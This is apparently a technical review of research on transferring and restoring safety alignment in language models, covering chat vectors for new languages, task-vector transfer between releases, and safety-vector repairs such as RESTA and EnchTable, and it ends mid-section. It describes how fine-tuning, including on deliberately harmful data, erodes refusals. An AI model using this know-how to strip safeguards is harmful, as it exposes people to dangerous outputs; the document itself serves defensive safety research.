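The safety tests that Yamaguchi and colleagues ran in these languages did not cover refusals. One of them, ToxiGen, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. The original aligned Qwen2.5 averaged only 9% across the seven languages. Further training on ordinary text raised this to 20%, and adding the chat vector gave 22%. Since ordinary text does not teach a model to refuse, the improvement probably comes more from better command of the language than from better alignment.

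*Enemray* (2026) continues pretraining a base model on Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect, and adds the resulting weight changes to the instruct model. This produces the same model as adding the full chat vector to the Hassaniya base model, because both methods add the same two weight differences to the original base model. It therefore carries the same risks, even though it might look like direct adaptation or be described as transferring language instead of chat behaviour.

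### Refusals in Basque

Direct adaptation did better in the most thorough comparison of starting points. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 versions of Llama 3.1 8B for Basque, using about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text. Some versions started from Meta's base model and others from its instruct model. The researchers also trained some versions on a million English instructions and answers sampled from the instruct model, on Basque translations of these, or on both.

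When trained on Basque text and both sets of instructions, the version that started from the instruct model averaged 64.2% on Basque benchmarks, compared with 61.2% for the version that started from the base model. About 1,680 Basque speakers also compared answers from pairs of models, making 12,890 choices in all. Sainz and colleagues turned these choices into ratings, which were 1,050 for the instruct version and 1,025 for the base version. Under their formula, that gap means people would prefer the instruct version only about 52% of the time.

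Mixing instructions into the training mattered more. A version that started from the instruct model and trained only on Basque text was rated 942. Adding the English instructions raised the rating to 1,038, equivalent to winning about 56% of the time against the version without them. These instructions came from the original instruct model, so any team can produce them without outside data. They seem to help the model retain its ability to converse while it learns the language, which is a different way to counter the erosion that Huang and colleagues had seen.

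Unlike the other studies of direct adaptation and merging described here, Sainz and colleagues also tested refusals in their target language, Basque. They wrote 50 prompts on self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content. Some prompts were clearly unsafe, and others only resembled unsafe ones. Three people labelled the answers. The violation rate is the share of unsafe prompts that a model answered unsafely. Both adapted 8B models in the table learned from Basque text and English instructions.

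| Model | Violations in Basque | Violations in English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not adapted | 8% | 4% |
| 8B, adapted from the instruct model | 24% | 16% |
| 8B, adapted from the base model | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, not adapted | 20% | 8% |
| 70B, adapted from the instruct model | 4% | 4% |

Starting from the instruct model roughly halved the violations in Basque, but the difference could be chance. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests the test used 25 unsafe prompts, so the two adapted 8B models would have differed by about five answers. The rise in English violations from 4% to 16% would be only three answers, though it fits other evidence that further training weakens refusals.

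The lowest 8B figure is also misleading. The original model violated the rules on only 8% of Basque prompts because it understood Basque poorly and gave inconsistent but harmless replies. A safety score can therefore look good because the model answers in another language or cannot understand the question. In both cases, teaching the model the language may worsen the score even if its alignment has not changed.

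The 70B model understood Basque better from the start, and its violations fell from 20% to 4% after adaptation. That is again a difference of about four answers, but it is possible that learning a language helps a large model apply refusals it already has. Over-refusal was rare, as only the model adapted from the base model refused any harmless prompts, at a rate of 4% and only in English.

Sainz and colleagues showed that starting from an aligned model can be useful. But they did not add a chat vector to their Basque base model, so we can't tell from their results whether training an aligned model on Basque works better than training the base model and adding the alignment afterwards.

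### Merging with a language expert

A team that has some instruction data can combine the approaches. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, did this for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 base model on a mixture of English and the new language, then fine-tuned it on instructions in both. They call the result a language expert. Their merged model is

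base model + α × (aligned model − base model) + β × (expert − base model)

The first difference is the chat vector. The second contains both the language update and what the expert learned from its instructions. Zamir and colleagues made the coefficients of the two differences add up to 1, and for Chichewa they chose 0.4 for the chat vector and 0.6 for the expert. An expert coefficient of 0.7 gave the best Chichewa scores, but English performance fell. A chat vector coefficient below 0.5 fits the result from Chinese-Alpaca, where a model already trained to follow Chinese instructions did not need the full vector.

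The merged model kept most of what the expert had learned, averaging 50.9% on Chichewa benchmarks compared with 36.9% for the original 4B aligned model. It also recovered much of the ability in other languages that the expert had lost.

The expert scored much worse than the original model on safety tests, and merging recovered most of the loss. For the 4B Chichewa model, the ToxiGen score fell from 81.5% to 42.5% in the expert and returned to 77.6% after merging. A score for toxicity in the model's continuations of provocative text, where lower is better, rose from 0.35 to 4.79 in the expert and fell to 1.44 after merging, still about four times its original level. The 12B models recovered more fully on ToxiGen and on a test of social bias, but their toxicity scores also remained about four times their original level.

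All of these safety tests were in English. They show that the merged model is less likely than the expert to produce biased or toxic English text, which is useful because people will use it in both languages, but they do not measure whether it refuses harmful requests in Chichewa or Māori. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages, and they call for test sets that include harmful requests and reflect local norms.

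### Testing refusals in the new language

The aligned model's refusals may not work in every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that an unmodified, aligned Qwen2.5 model complied with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik but refused most of them in Belarusian. Continual pretraining might help such a model recognise harmful requests in the new language, but tests in English would not show whether it had.

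Better tests are starting to appear. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides safety prompts in ten African languages with English translations, so a team can compare how a model responds to the same request in each language and in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates to produce safety training data in many languages, and measures over-refusal language by language, including in languages such as Basque that it excluded from training. With such data, a team could add a chat vector and then train refusals directly in the new language, instead of relying on English refusals to carry over.

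If refusals are graded by checking for stock phrases, a refusal in Chichewa would count as compliance unless the list included Chichewa phrases, while an English refusal to the same prompt would count as a refusal. *AfriGuard* also includes a trained classifier that labels answers as refusals or non-refusals. With such a classifier and a language detector, a team could report how often its model refuses in the user's own language.

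## Moving alignment to a newer base model or a specialist model

Developers release updated base models with the same size and architecture, and other teams continue training a base model on medicine, finance or code. Adding the existing chat vector can turn either kind of changed base model into a chat model without further training, as it did for base models adapted to new languages.

Most tests of this idea measured whether the new model followed instructions or solved problems. Only two of the studies described here, both of specialist models, tested how the model responded to harmful requests.

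### From one release to the next

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the chat vectors from the 8B versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, added each to the other release's base model, and compared the results with Meta's own instruct models. The table covers five of their six tests. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

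| Model | Following instructions | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5% | 55.6% | 17.3% | 22.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 vector | 76.6% | 82.8% | 44.7% | 25.9% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6% | 81.1% | 28.8% | 31.5% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4% | 56.6% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 83.3% | 79.8% | 29.9% | 32.6% | 65.1% |
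| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5% | 86.5% | 50.3% | 31.3% | 72.9% |

Both transfers produced models that follow instructions about as well as Meta's. The other scores mostly depend on which vector the model received. The new base with the old vector scored 29.9% on MATH, close to the old instruct model's 28.8% and far below the new one's 50.3%. The two base models score within two points of each other on every test, so the difference between the instruct models comes almost entirely from the later training. A team that moves an old vector to a new base should therefore expect the old model's skills and probably its refusal behavior, including any weaknesses that the developer has since fixed.

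Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, ran the same test at Meta with larger models. They report that the Llama 3.1 70B base with the Llama 3 vector averaged 75.9 over 12 benchmarks, about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's 80.1. The old Llama 3 Instruct model averaged 76.2, so at this size a user would have done just as well on these benchmarks by keeping it. With the 8B models, the transfer gained about one point over the old chat model.

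The transfer is more useful when the new base model has been trained on information that the old one hasn't. To test this, Cao and colleagues continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base models on an invented document about a neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy, then added the Llama 3.1 chat vector. The resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the official instruct models answered none. But the 8B model's score fell from 69.5% to 60.4% on a coding test and from 67.9% to 56.5% on a test of calling software tools. The 70B model lost 1.2 and 4.4 points on the same tests.

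Updating the instruct model directly instead can make it worse at following instructions. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B Instruct on a billion tokens of recent news, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 53% to 41%. When they trained the base model on the same news and then added the chat vector, the share was 58%. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found in Chinese. On GSM8K, the model with the added vector solved more problems than the directly updated model (73% compared with 68%), but it scored lower when the answer also had to follow a fixed format (50% compared with 55%).

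Developers train refusals partly through preference methods such as DPO, so it matters whether the changes from those methods also transfer. Lin and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They added each version's weight difference from the Llama 3.1 base to the Llama 3.0 base. The resulting model scored 69.1% on following instructions with the vector from supervised fine-tuning and 82.9% with the vector that also included DPO. Tülu 3 itself scored 72.0% and 81.7% at these stages, so the effect of preference training did transfer. This suggests that refusals might transfer too, but none of these three studies sent the models harmful requests.

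### When the transfer fails

To find the limits of transfer, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pretraining). They took three checkpoints from the first stage, which used general web text, and two from the second, which used higher-quality text and more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting vector to the other four checkpoints.

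The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. When the vector from the checkpoint just before it was added instead of fine-tuning, it scored 77.1%. With the vector from the earliest checkpoint, it scored 19.6%, so adding that vector removed most of its mathematical ability. Lin and colleagues conclude that the transfer works best when the two models are close to each other in the same low-error region of the weights.

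Distance does not explain all of Lin and colleagues' results. They also added the finished OLMo 2 model's chat vector to the last first-stage checkpoint. The checkpoint's instruction-following score rose by 52.6 points, exactly as much as the finished base model had gained from the training itself. Its GSM8K score rose by 15.8 points, compared with 18.1 for the finished model. Yet the mathematics vector from the last second-stage checkpoint gave this same model no benefit. The two vectors came from similar points in training, and Lin and colleagues do not explain why their effects were so different. The chat vector did fail on a much earlier checkpoint, where it lowered the MMLU score from 25.0%, which is chance level, to 1.4%.

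Vectors can transfer poorly even between models of the same family. Jindal and colleagues exchanged vectors between the 1.5B versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5. The Qwen 2.5 vector raised the share of instructions followed from 28% to 39% on its own base model, but only from 26% to 27% on the Qwen 2 base. They suggest that the models' small size explains the weak transfer. The difference between the two base models could equally be the cause, but they did not measure it.

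Even a failed transfer can be a good starting point for training. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo model that had fallen to 19.6%, it scored 78.6%, three points more than the same checkpoint fine-tuned without the vector. But this requires the training data that the transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Models trained on rare programming languages

Gleam and MoonBit are programming languages so new that language models have seen very little code written in them. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) continued pretraining two base models, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 8B, on the little public code and documentation available. They used LoRA and at most 28 million tokens per language. They then added each model's official chat vector and measured how often the model's first attempt at a programming task passed every test.

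Adding the vector raised this pass rate by an average of 12 percentage points and by as much as 33. On the Gleam version of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the 32B model improved from 33% to 56% and the 8B model from 19% to 52%. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed no gain. The 8B model with the vector did better than Qwen 3 32B Instruct, even after Giagnorio and colleagues had fine-tuned the larger model on the same languages.

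The 8B model's syntax errors in MoonBit rose from 545 to 1,863 after the vector was added, although its pass rates held steady or improved because it made fewer errors of other kinds. The 32B model's syntax errors fell by almost three quarters. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for both the new syntax and instruction following. The vector may also have overwritten some of what the model had just learned. They measured only whether the programs worked, so we don't know whether either model would refuse to write malicious code.

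### Specialist models and harmful requests

Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, did test safety. Their method, MergeAlign, adds two differences to the base model:

merged model = base model + (domain model − base model) + (aligned model − base model)

The first difference is the domain vector, so this is the same as adding the full chat vector to the domain model.

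The experiments used two public models built on Llama 3 8B, one for medicine and one for finance, and the chat vector from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They measured safety with 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers and 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails benchmark. Separate classifier models labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The knowledge score is the average over five tests in the model's field.

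| Model | Safe answers, provocative prompts | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 29.7% | 67.8% | 61.4 |
| Medical model + chat vector | 98.3% | 99.7% | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (medicine) | 98.8% | 99.3% | 58.1 |
| Financial model | 53.0% | 79.7% | 74.5 |
| Financial model + chat vector | 97.9% | 99.7% | 74.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (finance) | 98.8% | 99.3% | 70.8 |

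The merged models were about as safe as Meta's instruct model and kept nearly all of their average domain knowledge. The provocative prompts are better evidence of safety than the BeaverTails prompts, because the Llama 3 base model, with no safety training, already answered 71% of the latter safely. The medical model was less safe when trained on preference data than when the vector was added. The best training attempt, which changed all the weights, reached 89.6% on BeaverTails and lowered the knowledge score to 58.6.

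However, the averages hide losses on individual tests. The financial model's score fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on multi-turn questions about financial reports and from 63.6 to 58.2 on recognising names in text. Its score for judging the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3, which offset most of these losses in the average. A team that needs a particular skill should test it directly.

A safe answer can also be a warning rather than a refusal, and the classifiers would accept either. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the original domain model gave instructions, while the merged model warned that doing so was dangerous. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which matters for a medical model because many ordinary questions about drugs or poisons sound dangerous.

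Cao and colleagues found that a medical vector and the Llama 3.1 chat vector both worked best at full strength. When they added half of each to the Llama 3.1 base, the model averaged 84% on six medical subjects, compared with 90% when they added the full medical vector alone. But its score for following instructions rose from 75% to 82%.

MergeAlign also failed in one case when Thakkar and colleagues applied it to Qwen 2.5 models specialised in code and mathematics. The code model became safer and lost little ability, but the mathematics model became worse at mathematics and less safe. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The specialised training may also have moved the model too far from the base, as happened with the distant OLMo checkpoints.

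In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) conclude that no fixed vector can repair unsafe LoRA updates in every field. They studied updates that people download and add to a base model to make it a specialist. For each of eight fields, they trained one update on specialist data alone and another on the same data mixed with safety examples. Across seven base models, the average attack success rate was 69.8% with the first kind and 1.4% with the second. The weight change that would turn an unsafe update into its safe counterpart in one field was nearly at right angles to the change needed in another.

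NeWTral is a network trained on pairs of unsafe and safe updates to compute a separate correction for each new update. It lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the specialist knowledge. Including safety examples in the original training gave a much lower attack success rate of 1.4%.

Thakkar and colleagues made both the medical and the financial model safe with the same chat vector, which counts against the strongest reading of this conclusion. Training can still reach safety through different weight changes in different fields, even if a single shared change would also work. Two fields and one base model are too few to show that a shared change usually works.

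### Base models that do not match

Adding one model's vector directly to a separately pretrained model usually doesn't work, because the two models' hidden units are in different orders. Suppose a layer has two units and fine-tuning increases a weight in the first by 0.3. If the corresponding unit comes second in the other model, adding (0.3, 0) changes the wrong unit. Reordering the vector to (0, 0.3) corrects this.

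*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find the right order without any data. The method first pairs up the two models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. It compares heads by the singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't change when its rows are reordered. It then matches the units within each pair of heads, reorders the task vector accordingly and adds it to the new model.

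Rinaldi and colleagues tested reordering on two CLIP image models with the same architecture and different pretraining data. Adding the vector without reordering lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by as much as 22 points. With reordering, accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 5.0 points. The largest gain was in classifying satellite images, where the new model went from 49% to 54%. The old model had scored above 95% on that task after fine-tuning. Reordering therefore prevented the loss of accuracy but transferred only a small part of the skill. The tests covered image and text classifiers, so it is unclear whether refusals would transfer better.

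Later methods relax the requirements further. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses the new model's gradients to decide which parts of the vector to keep. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) transfers vectors between models of different widths by matching the vector's effect on the models' internal activations instead of matching the weights.

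Problems can arise even when the new model is a further-trained version of the old one. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, trained LoRA updates on Qwen3-4B to predict how 19 individual people would tag films. They then copied the updates to a newer release, which Qwen's developers had trained further from the same model, keeping its architecture and vocabulary. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and predictions got worse for 18 of the 19 people. The fall in the average understated how much had changed, because the new model also got wrong 23% of the answers that the old one had got right. Similarly, a model could refuse as many harmful requests as before and still comply with some that it used to refuse, so a team should compare the two models request by request.

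Chen and colleagues had the old model answer a set of stored prompts, then trained an update for the new model to reproduce those answers. This preserved the original accuracy, even on new models with different layers and vocabularies. A team could transfer an old model's refusals in the same way. This would require some training and a set of harmful prompts, but the two models' weights would not have to match.

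## Adding a safety vector back after fine-tuning

When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a user can try to restore them by adding a safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues called this method RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It worked well on the Llama 2 models they tested. Results on newer models vary widely, partly because researchers have added vectors of very different sizes.

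### The reasoning behind RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues start from an assumption about what fine-tuning does to the weights:

fine-tuning update = useful shift − λ × safety vector

The useful shift is the change that would have taught the model its task without affecting its refusals. The number λ measures how far fine-tuning also moved the model away from safety. Adding the safety vector with coefficient γ then gives

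repaired model = aligned model + useful shift − (λ − γ) × safety vector

If γ equals λ, the last term disappears and the model has both its new skill and its old refusals. If γ is smaller, some of the damage remains. If γ is larger, the model is pushed further toward refusing than the aligned model was, and may refuse harmless requests.

The safety vector is a harmful fine-tuning update with its sign reversed, so the first equation implies that harmless fine-tuning contains a scaled-down copy of harmful fine-tuning. Anyone can write any update in this form, with any λ, by calling the remainder the useful shift, so the algebra alone is not evidence for this claim. The method depends on the assumption that, for some λ, the remainder teaches the task and leaves refusals intact. The user sees only the whole update and cannot directly find that λ. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not estimate it and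 used γ = 0.5 for every model in their main experiments.

Suppose one weight controls refusals and another controls the task. The safety vector is (0.4, 0) and the fine-tuning update is (−0.1, 0.6), so λ is 0.25. Adding half the vector changes the update to (0.1, 0.6), which overshoots on refusals but doesn't affect the task. Suppose instead that the harmful training behind the safety vector also affected the task weight, making the vector (0.4, −0.2). Adding half of it gives (0.1, 0.5), and the model loses some of what it learned. Fine-tuning might also have weakened refusals through a third weight that the safety vector doesn't change. No value of γ would reverse that change, although the vector might still strengthen refusals in another way.

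### Dropping part of the update with DARE

RESTA has an optional step called DARE, for "drop and rescale", which changes the fine-tuning update before the user adds the safety vector. DARE sets each number in the update to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.3, a change of 0.07 becomes either 0 or 0.10, and its average over many random draws is still 0.07.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE and found that it does surprisingly little harm to models. After dropping 90% of an update, the internal representations of the input tokens still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original ones, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Performance usually got worse without the rescaling. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) attributes DARE's small effect to the large number of weights, which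 makes the random errors largely average out, so the model's loss stays about the same.

Bhardwaj and colleagues hoped that using DARE to make the fine-tuning update sparser would make the safety vector more effective. But DARE also rescales the remaining weight changes, which keeps the update's average size in every direction. This is why it preserves the new skill, and by the same argument it should also preserve the loss of safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling may cancel the benefit of sparsity.

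### How much safety returned in Llama 2

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: English, Chinese and Hindi versions of Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, and GSM8K. They used each dataset twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which gave ten models to repair. They kept γ at 0.5 and p at 0.3 throughout.

They tested the models on CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions they wrote with the help of an unnamed, unaligned language model. It has 50 questions in each of 11 categories, such as fraud, malware and child abuse, based on the same usage policies as Qi and colleagues' test. The 100 questions used to make the safety vectors also came from CATQA, with harmful answers from the model fine-tuned on English Alpaca. CATQA is therefore not an independent test of the repair, so the results on three other sets of questions matter more.

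The table shows average unsafety scores over the five datasets, with DARE included in the repair. The share recovered is the drop in score after the repair divided by the rise caused by fine-tuning. For LoRA on CATQA, this is (33.57 − 12.17) / (33.57 − 2.18), or 68%.

| Questions | Original model | LoRA, before repair | LoRA, after repair | Share recovered | Full fine-tuning, before repair | Full fine-tuning, after repair | Share recovered |
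|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.18% | 33.57% | 12.17% | 68% | 22.16% | 4.34% | 89% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53% | 18.21% | 5.44% | 77% | 10.60% | 2.16% | 93% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.51% | 29.74% | 8.58% | 75% | 16.49% | 3.69% | 85% |
| DangerousQA | 1.51% | 7.83% | 1.41% | 102% | 5.69% | 1.19% | 108% |

(For full fine-tuning on the last two sets, the paper's printed averages do not match its scores for the individual models. The table uses averages calculated from those scores.)

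Recovery on the other sets was about as good or better, so the vectors did more than counteract the 100 questions used to create them. The model fine-tuned on English Alpaca, which had supplied the harmful answers, recovered no more safety on CATQA than the LoRA models did on average.

Recovering 68% of the lost safety still leaves an unsafety score more than five times the original. The LoRA model trained on code did worst, giving harmful answers to 20% of the CATQA questions even after the repair. LoRA also did more damage than full fine-tuning in these experiments, whereas Guo and colleagues found the reverse with Llama 3.1. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the default settings of their training software and did not explain the difference.

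DARE contributed little, and a user could reasonably skip it. On its own, it lowered the average CATQA score only from 33.57% to 31.50% after LoRA and from 22.16% to 22.02% after full fine-tuning. The one large drop was in the Hindi LoRA model, whose score fell from 21.16% to 8.97%. Combined with the safety vector, DARE lowered the LoRA models' average over the four sets of questions by about one percentage point, and it did not help after full fine-tuning.

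### What the repair cost in Llama 2

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the repair lowered the LoRA models' task performance by an average of 2.41%. This is a relative loss, and the average fall in percentage points was about 0.8. On HumanEval, the score fell from 15.85% to 14.63%, which means the model solved two fewer of the 164 problems, a relative loss of almost 8%. These figures are for the repair without DARE, while the safety scores in the table include it. With DARE, the average fall was about 1.1 percentage points.

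Fine-tuning with LoRA had improved task performance by only 4.1 points on average, and the repair removed about a fifth of that gain without DARE and about a quarter with it. Full fine-tuning had improved performance by 6.1 points, of which the repair removed less than 0.1 points.

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for one model, which they had fine-tuned on Chinese Alpaca. As γ rose to 1, the model became about as safe as the original on CATQA, while its task performance stayed close to its fine-tuned level. In their equation, this would put λ near 1 for this model, twice the γ they used elsewhere. But one cannot tell from an unsafety score when γ has passed λ, and they did not measure over-refusal. Fine-tuning had also raised the Chinese task score only from 61.4% to 65.0%, so the model had little improvement to lose.

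### Weaker recovery in Chinese and Vietnamese

The safety vectors came from English questions and answers, so they might not restore refusals as well in other languages. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CATQA into Chinese and Vietnamese and had a proficient speaker correct the translations. The original Llama 2 was less safe in these languages than in English, with unsafety scores of 15.3% in Chinese and 10.2% in Vietnamese.

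They tested the models fine-tuned on Chinese and English Alpaca, repairing them without DARE. On questions translated into Chinese, the repair lowered the LoRA models' average rate of harmful answers from 55.1% to 37.8%, recovering 44% of the lost safety, compared with 63% in English. On questions translated into Vietnamese, it lowered the fully fine-tuned models' rate from 45.5% to 24.1%, recovering 61%, compared with 79% in English.

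The other two results are unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported identical repaired scores (25.27% and 29.51%) for the LoRA models in Vietnamese and the fully fine-tuned models in Chinese, in both the preprint and the published version. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both models, so one pair is probably a copying error, but the paper doesn't show which.

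### Repeating RESTA on newer models

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) rebuilt RESTA in *SafeMERGE* to compare it with their own method, which changes only some layers. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models on GSM8K and, separately, on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Because the harmful data from the original RESTA study was unavailable, they trained the unaligned counterparts on two public sets of harmful questions. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that 0.5 worked best. The table shows the models fine-tuned on GSM8K, with unsafety scores on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

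| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, repaired | Unsafety, original | Unsafety, fine-tuned | Unsafety, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7% | 27.4% | 24.9% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4% | 70.1% | 60.7% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% |

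Refusals returned almost fully in three of the four models, but the models lost most of the new skill. Fine-tuning had raised Qwen-2.5's score by 22.4 points, and the repair removed 20.7 of them. Similarly, on PubMedQA the models kept between 11% and 37% of their gains. On a second set of harmful requests, the repair slightly raised the unsafety score of the Qwen-2 model trained on PubMedQA, from 13.2% to 14.8%.

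A user who gives up nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning might as well go back to the original aligned model, which refuses harmful requests at least as well and needs no repair. MMLU scores would not reveal this problem, because they fell by about a point or less.

These losses are much greater than those Bhardwaj and colleagues reported. Djuhera and colleagues had their own method to promote, but the difference also has technical causes. In their trials of DARE, they kept only 10% to 50% of the numbers, compared with 70% in the original study. They found that DARE made the repaired models safer but reduced task accuracy further, and that dropping more of the numbers made this trade-off worse.

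The same coefficient may also make a modest repair in one study and a very large one in another, because safety vectors differ in length. If one team's harmful training moves the weights twice as far as another's, its safety vector is twice as long, and adding half of it changes the weights as much as adding all of the other team's.

### EnchTable

*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this problem by setting the size of the added vector relative to the fine-tuning update. It also makes the vector differently and shrinks it in layers where it might interfere with the task.

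They start, as in RESTA, by training an aligned model on harmful answers, in this case 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. During this training, they replace the model's output with a linear approximation:

output at new weights ≈ output at old weights + weight change × gradient

In this approximation, the effects of separate weight changes add up, as task arithmetic requires. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found that training with this approximation improves weight disentanglement. Wu and colleagues expect it to give a vector that affects refusals and little else. But they add the vector to an ordinary, nonlinear model, so the approximation does not guarantee that result.

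They then calculate the coefficient from the lengths of the two weight changes:

coefficient = β × length of fine-tuning update / length of safety vector

The fine-tuning update here is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the pretrained model's weights. With the default β of 0.1, the safety vector is scaled to a tenth of the update's length before it is added. If the update has length 20 and the safety vector has length 4, the scaling coefficient is 0.1 × 20 / 4 = 0.5.

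The last adjustment scales the safety vector separately in each layer. It finds the main directions of the safety vector and of the fine-tuning update, calculates a score s for how much they overlap, and multiplies that layer's part of the safety vector by e^(−s). A layer with no overlap receives its full part of the vector, and one with a score of 1 receives 37% of it. Zhou and colleagues go further by keeping only a few of the vector's directions.

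Wu and colleagues compared this method with RESTA on public models for code, mathematics and medicine, and on one model they trained themselves with LoRA. The table gives average unsafety scores over four sets of harmful questions, followed by average task scores. The EnchTable results come from the version that changes only the attention layers.

| Model | Unsafety, before repair | Unsafety, RESTA | Unsafety, EnchTable | Task, before repair | Task, RESTA | Task, EnchTable |
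|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Mistral, general | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 with LoRA, code | 27.3% | 27.6% | 5.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |

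RESTA made the medical model less safe and much worse at medicine, but had almost no effect on the Mistral and LoRA models. This suggests that the vector was too large for some models and too small for others. If so, part of EnchTable's advantage comes from choosing a suitable coefficient for each model, and RESTA might have done better if Wu and colleagues had tuned its coefficient separately for each one.

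Their tests of each component leave the same doubt. When they added the new kind of vector to the code model without adjusting its length, the task scores did not change and the unsafety score was 80.6%. The unadjusted vector was evidently too short to matter, so the adjustment must have lengthened it in this case. When they kept the adjustment but made the vector by ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the unsafety score was 63.7% and the task score fell to 57.7%. They take this as evidence for the linear approximation. But RESTA also uses an ordinary vector, and it had reduced the same model's unsafety score to 2.0%, so the ordinary vector can clearly work at some other coefficient.

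Adding more of a safety vector does not always make a model safer. In the sweep over β, the code model's unsafety score fell until β reached about 0.12 and then rose again, while its task scores declined throughout. The score probably rose because a large enough vector takes the model beyond the region where the effects of weight changes add up. RESTA's equation assumes that they do, in which case a larger coefficient should only make the model refuse more. If a repaired model still gives harmful answers, either a smaller or a larger coefficient might therefore help.

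The quality of the vector also depends on how long the harmful training runs. After too few steps, the unaligned counterpart was not harmful enough, and its vector reduced task performance without restoring much safety. Training for too many steps also produced a vector that failed to restore safety, and Wu and colleagues think this is because the counterpart overfitted to its harmful examples. When the harmful training started from a base model instead of an aligned one, the repaired code model still had an unsafety score of 72.7%, since a base model has few refusals for harmful training to remove.

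EnchTable took 395 seconds to repair the code model, while DPO took about five hours. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference warned that tuning EnchTable's settings could add a lot of computation, and they wanted tests on more tasks and more recent models. Ma and colleagues point out that the original RESTA study used only fixed questions, while Wu and colleagues also tested prompts designed to get around refusals.

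### Models fine-tuned on harmful data

All the repairs so far were for models whose developers had not tried to remove refusals. A company that fine-tunes models for customers may also receive harmful training data. In RESTA's terms, λ would be much larger for models trained on such data, so the company would need to add more of the safety vector.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They fully fine-tuned each model on three harmful datasets of different sizes, then applied RESTA and EnchTable. The table gives the unsafety scores on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

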